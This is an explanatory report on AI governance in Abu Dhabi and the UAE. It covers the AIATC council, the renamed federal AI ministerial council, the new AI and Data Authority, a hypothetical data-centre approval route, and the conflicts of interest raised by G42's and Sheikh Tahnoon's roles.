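In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the federal prime minister and Ruler of Dubai, renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. This federal council reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. It also supervises a two-year plan to move half of federal government services and operations to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with little human direction. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE and another brother of Abu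 Dhabi's Ruler, chairs the council.

The prime minister approved a third institution, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, in June 2026. The Dubai Media Office announced that Al Olama chairs it and that it reports directly to the Cabinet. It takes over the work of three older federal offices, including the minister's AI office and the UAE Data Office.

The Authority is the federal body most likely to affect Abu Dhabi, because one of its tasks is to align digital projects "at the federal and local levels", where "local" means the emirates. But the announcement mentions ensuring compliance only for federal entities, so the Authority may have to rely on persuasion with Abu Dhabi.

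Several AIATC members could help with that. Al Jaber and Al Suwaidi joined as federal ministers, Abushibs heads a federal audit body, and Sheikh Tahnoon is the national security adviser. But none of the announcements describes the AIATC as reporting to the Cabinet.

### How a data centre would get approved

Suppose an Abu Dhabi government department wanted to build a data centre for 400 million dirhams. Under the 2023 law on the Department of Government Enablement and two Executive Council resolutions in the Abu Dhabi Government's August 2023 Gazette, it would need to go through several bodies:

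1. The Department of Government Enablement would review the plan as a digital project.
2. The Abu Dhabi Centre for Projects and Infrastructure would review it as a construction project and send its recommendations to the chairman of the Department of Municipalities and Transport.
3. The Executive Council would decide whether to approve the project.
4. The department's own chairman could then award contracts worth up to 150 million dirhams each, while larger ones would go to the centre.
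5. If the cost later rose, the centre could approve an increase of up to 250 million dirhams. The Executive Council would have to approve anything above that.

The AIATC has no formal step in this process because the Executive Council adopted both resolutions before the AIATC existed. It could still affect the outcome earlier, by deciding that the emirate needs more computing power or that government bodies should share a few large sites. Under the 2025 law, a department working in the sector would have to follow such a decision. The federal AI and Data Authority might also want the project to fit national plans, but its announced tasks do not include approving an emirate's buildings.

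A commercial data centre would take another route. G42 leads the UAE–US AI Campus with partners including Oracle and Nvidia, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). The spending limits above apply to government entities, so they probably do not apply to G42. Foreign policy matters more, because the campus depends on American chips. G42's chief executive takes part when the AIATC reviews the project.

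### The argument over the council's design

The main argument for this arrangement is coordination. When the Ruler created the council, Middle East AI News wrote that there was "a good argument" for making technology spending part of the emirate's development policy. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds were all putting more money into technology. The newsletter wrote that the emirate also needed to present itself abroad as a partner, which required close alignment with foreign policy "at the highest level".

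The campus, for example, needs money, electricity, imported chips and an agreement with Washington. A council of ordinary officials would have to ask several higher-ranking people for each of these, but the AIATC's members include many of those people. The early launch of MGX also suggests that the council could act quickly, although planning may have started before the council existed.

Soliman (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the council's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, as "a central figure" in both technology and security. Soliman argues that the sheikh's visit to the Trump administration in March 2025 marked a major shift in US-UAE relations, with technology at the centre. His subject is diplomacy, but the visit also shows an advantage of the council's design, which is that its chairman can negotiate directly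 with the government of the country whose chips Abu Dhabi needs.

The same overlap creates a conflict of interest. If the council decided that Abu Dhabi should build more data centres, G42 could win some of the work, and G42's chairman and chief executive were both on the council when it began. The conflict is greater if Digital Policy Alert is right that the council identifies priorities and mechanisms for investment, because its members could then help choose both what public money should support and which company or fund should receive it. This is less of a concern with Mubadala, whose gains return to the government that owns it, than with G42, which has shareholders of its own.

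Criticism of Sheikh Tahnoon has focused on his own investments. Minority staff of the US Senate Banking Committee cite reporting that he signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* describes an investigation that linked him to a $500 million cryptocurrency deal and US approval of half a million advanced AI chips for the UAE. These allegations concern his private and diplomatic dealings and are not evidence that the AIATC acted improperly. They matter here because he chairs both the council and G42, which needs advanced AI chips.

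Many of the outside analysts have ties to one side or the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's author disclosed visiting the UAE on a trip that the Middle East Institute organised and the UAE's embassy paid for. Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) acknowledge in *The new playbook for AI leadership* that Google supported their report on the UAE. Their centre at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, also receives money from the UAE embassy for other work. The Senate staff work for President Trump's political opponents. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by scholars who also travelled to the country, treats the subject as a question of American AI leadership and export policy. An outside study of how the AIATC makes decisions would be more useful here than any of these.

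Abu Dhabi could reduce the conflict by, for example, requiring members to declare their interests and leave the room when the council discusses their companies. The Media Office and WAM have not mentioned such a rule. Abushibs, who heads an audit body, might provide some scrutiny, but if that body examined one of the council's decisions, he could be reviewing a decision he had helped to make.

There is no public evidence that the council has favoured G42 in a particular decision, but the official accounts of its meetings are too brief to rule it out. WAM's report on the October 2026 meeting lists the campus among the subjects discussed and Peng Xiao among those present, without specifying whether he took part in that discussion.
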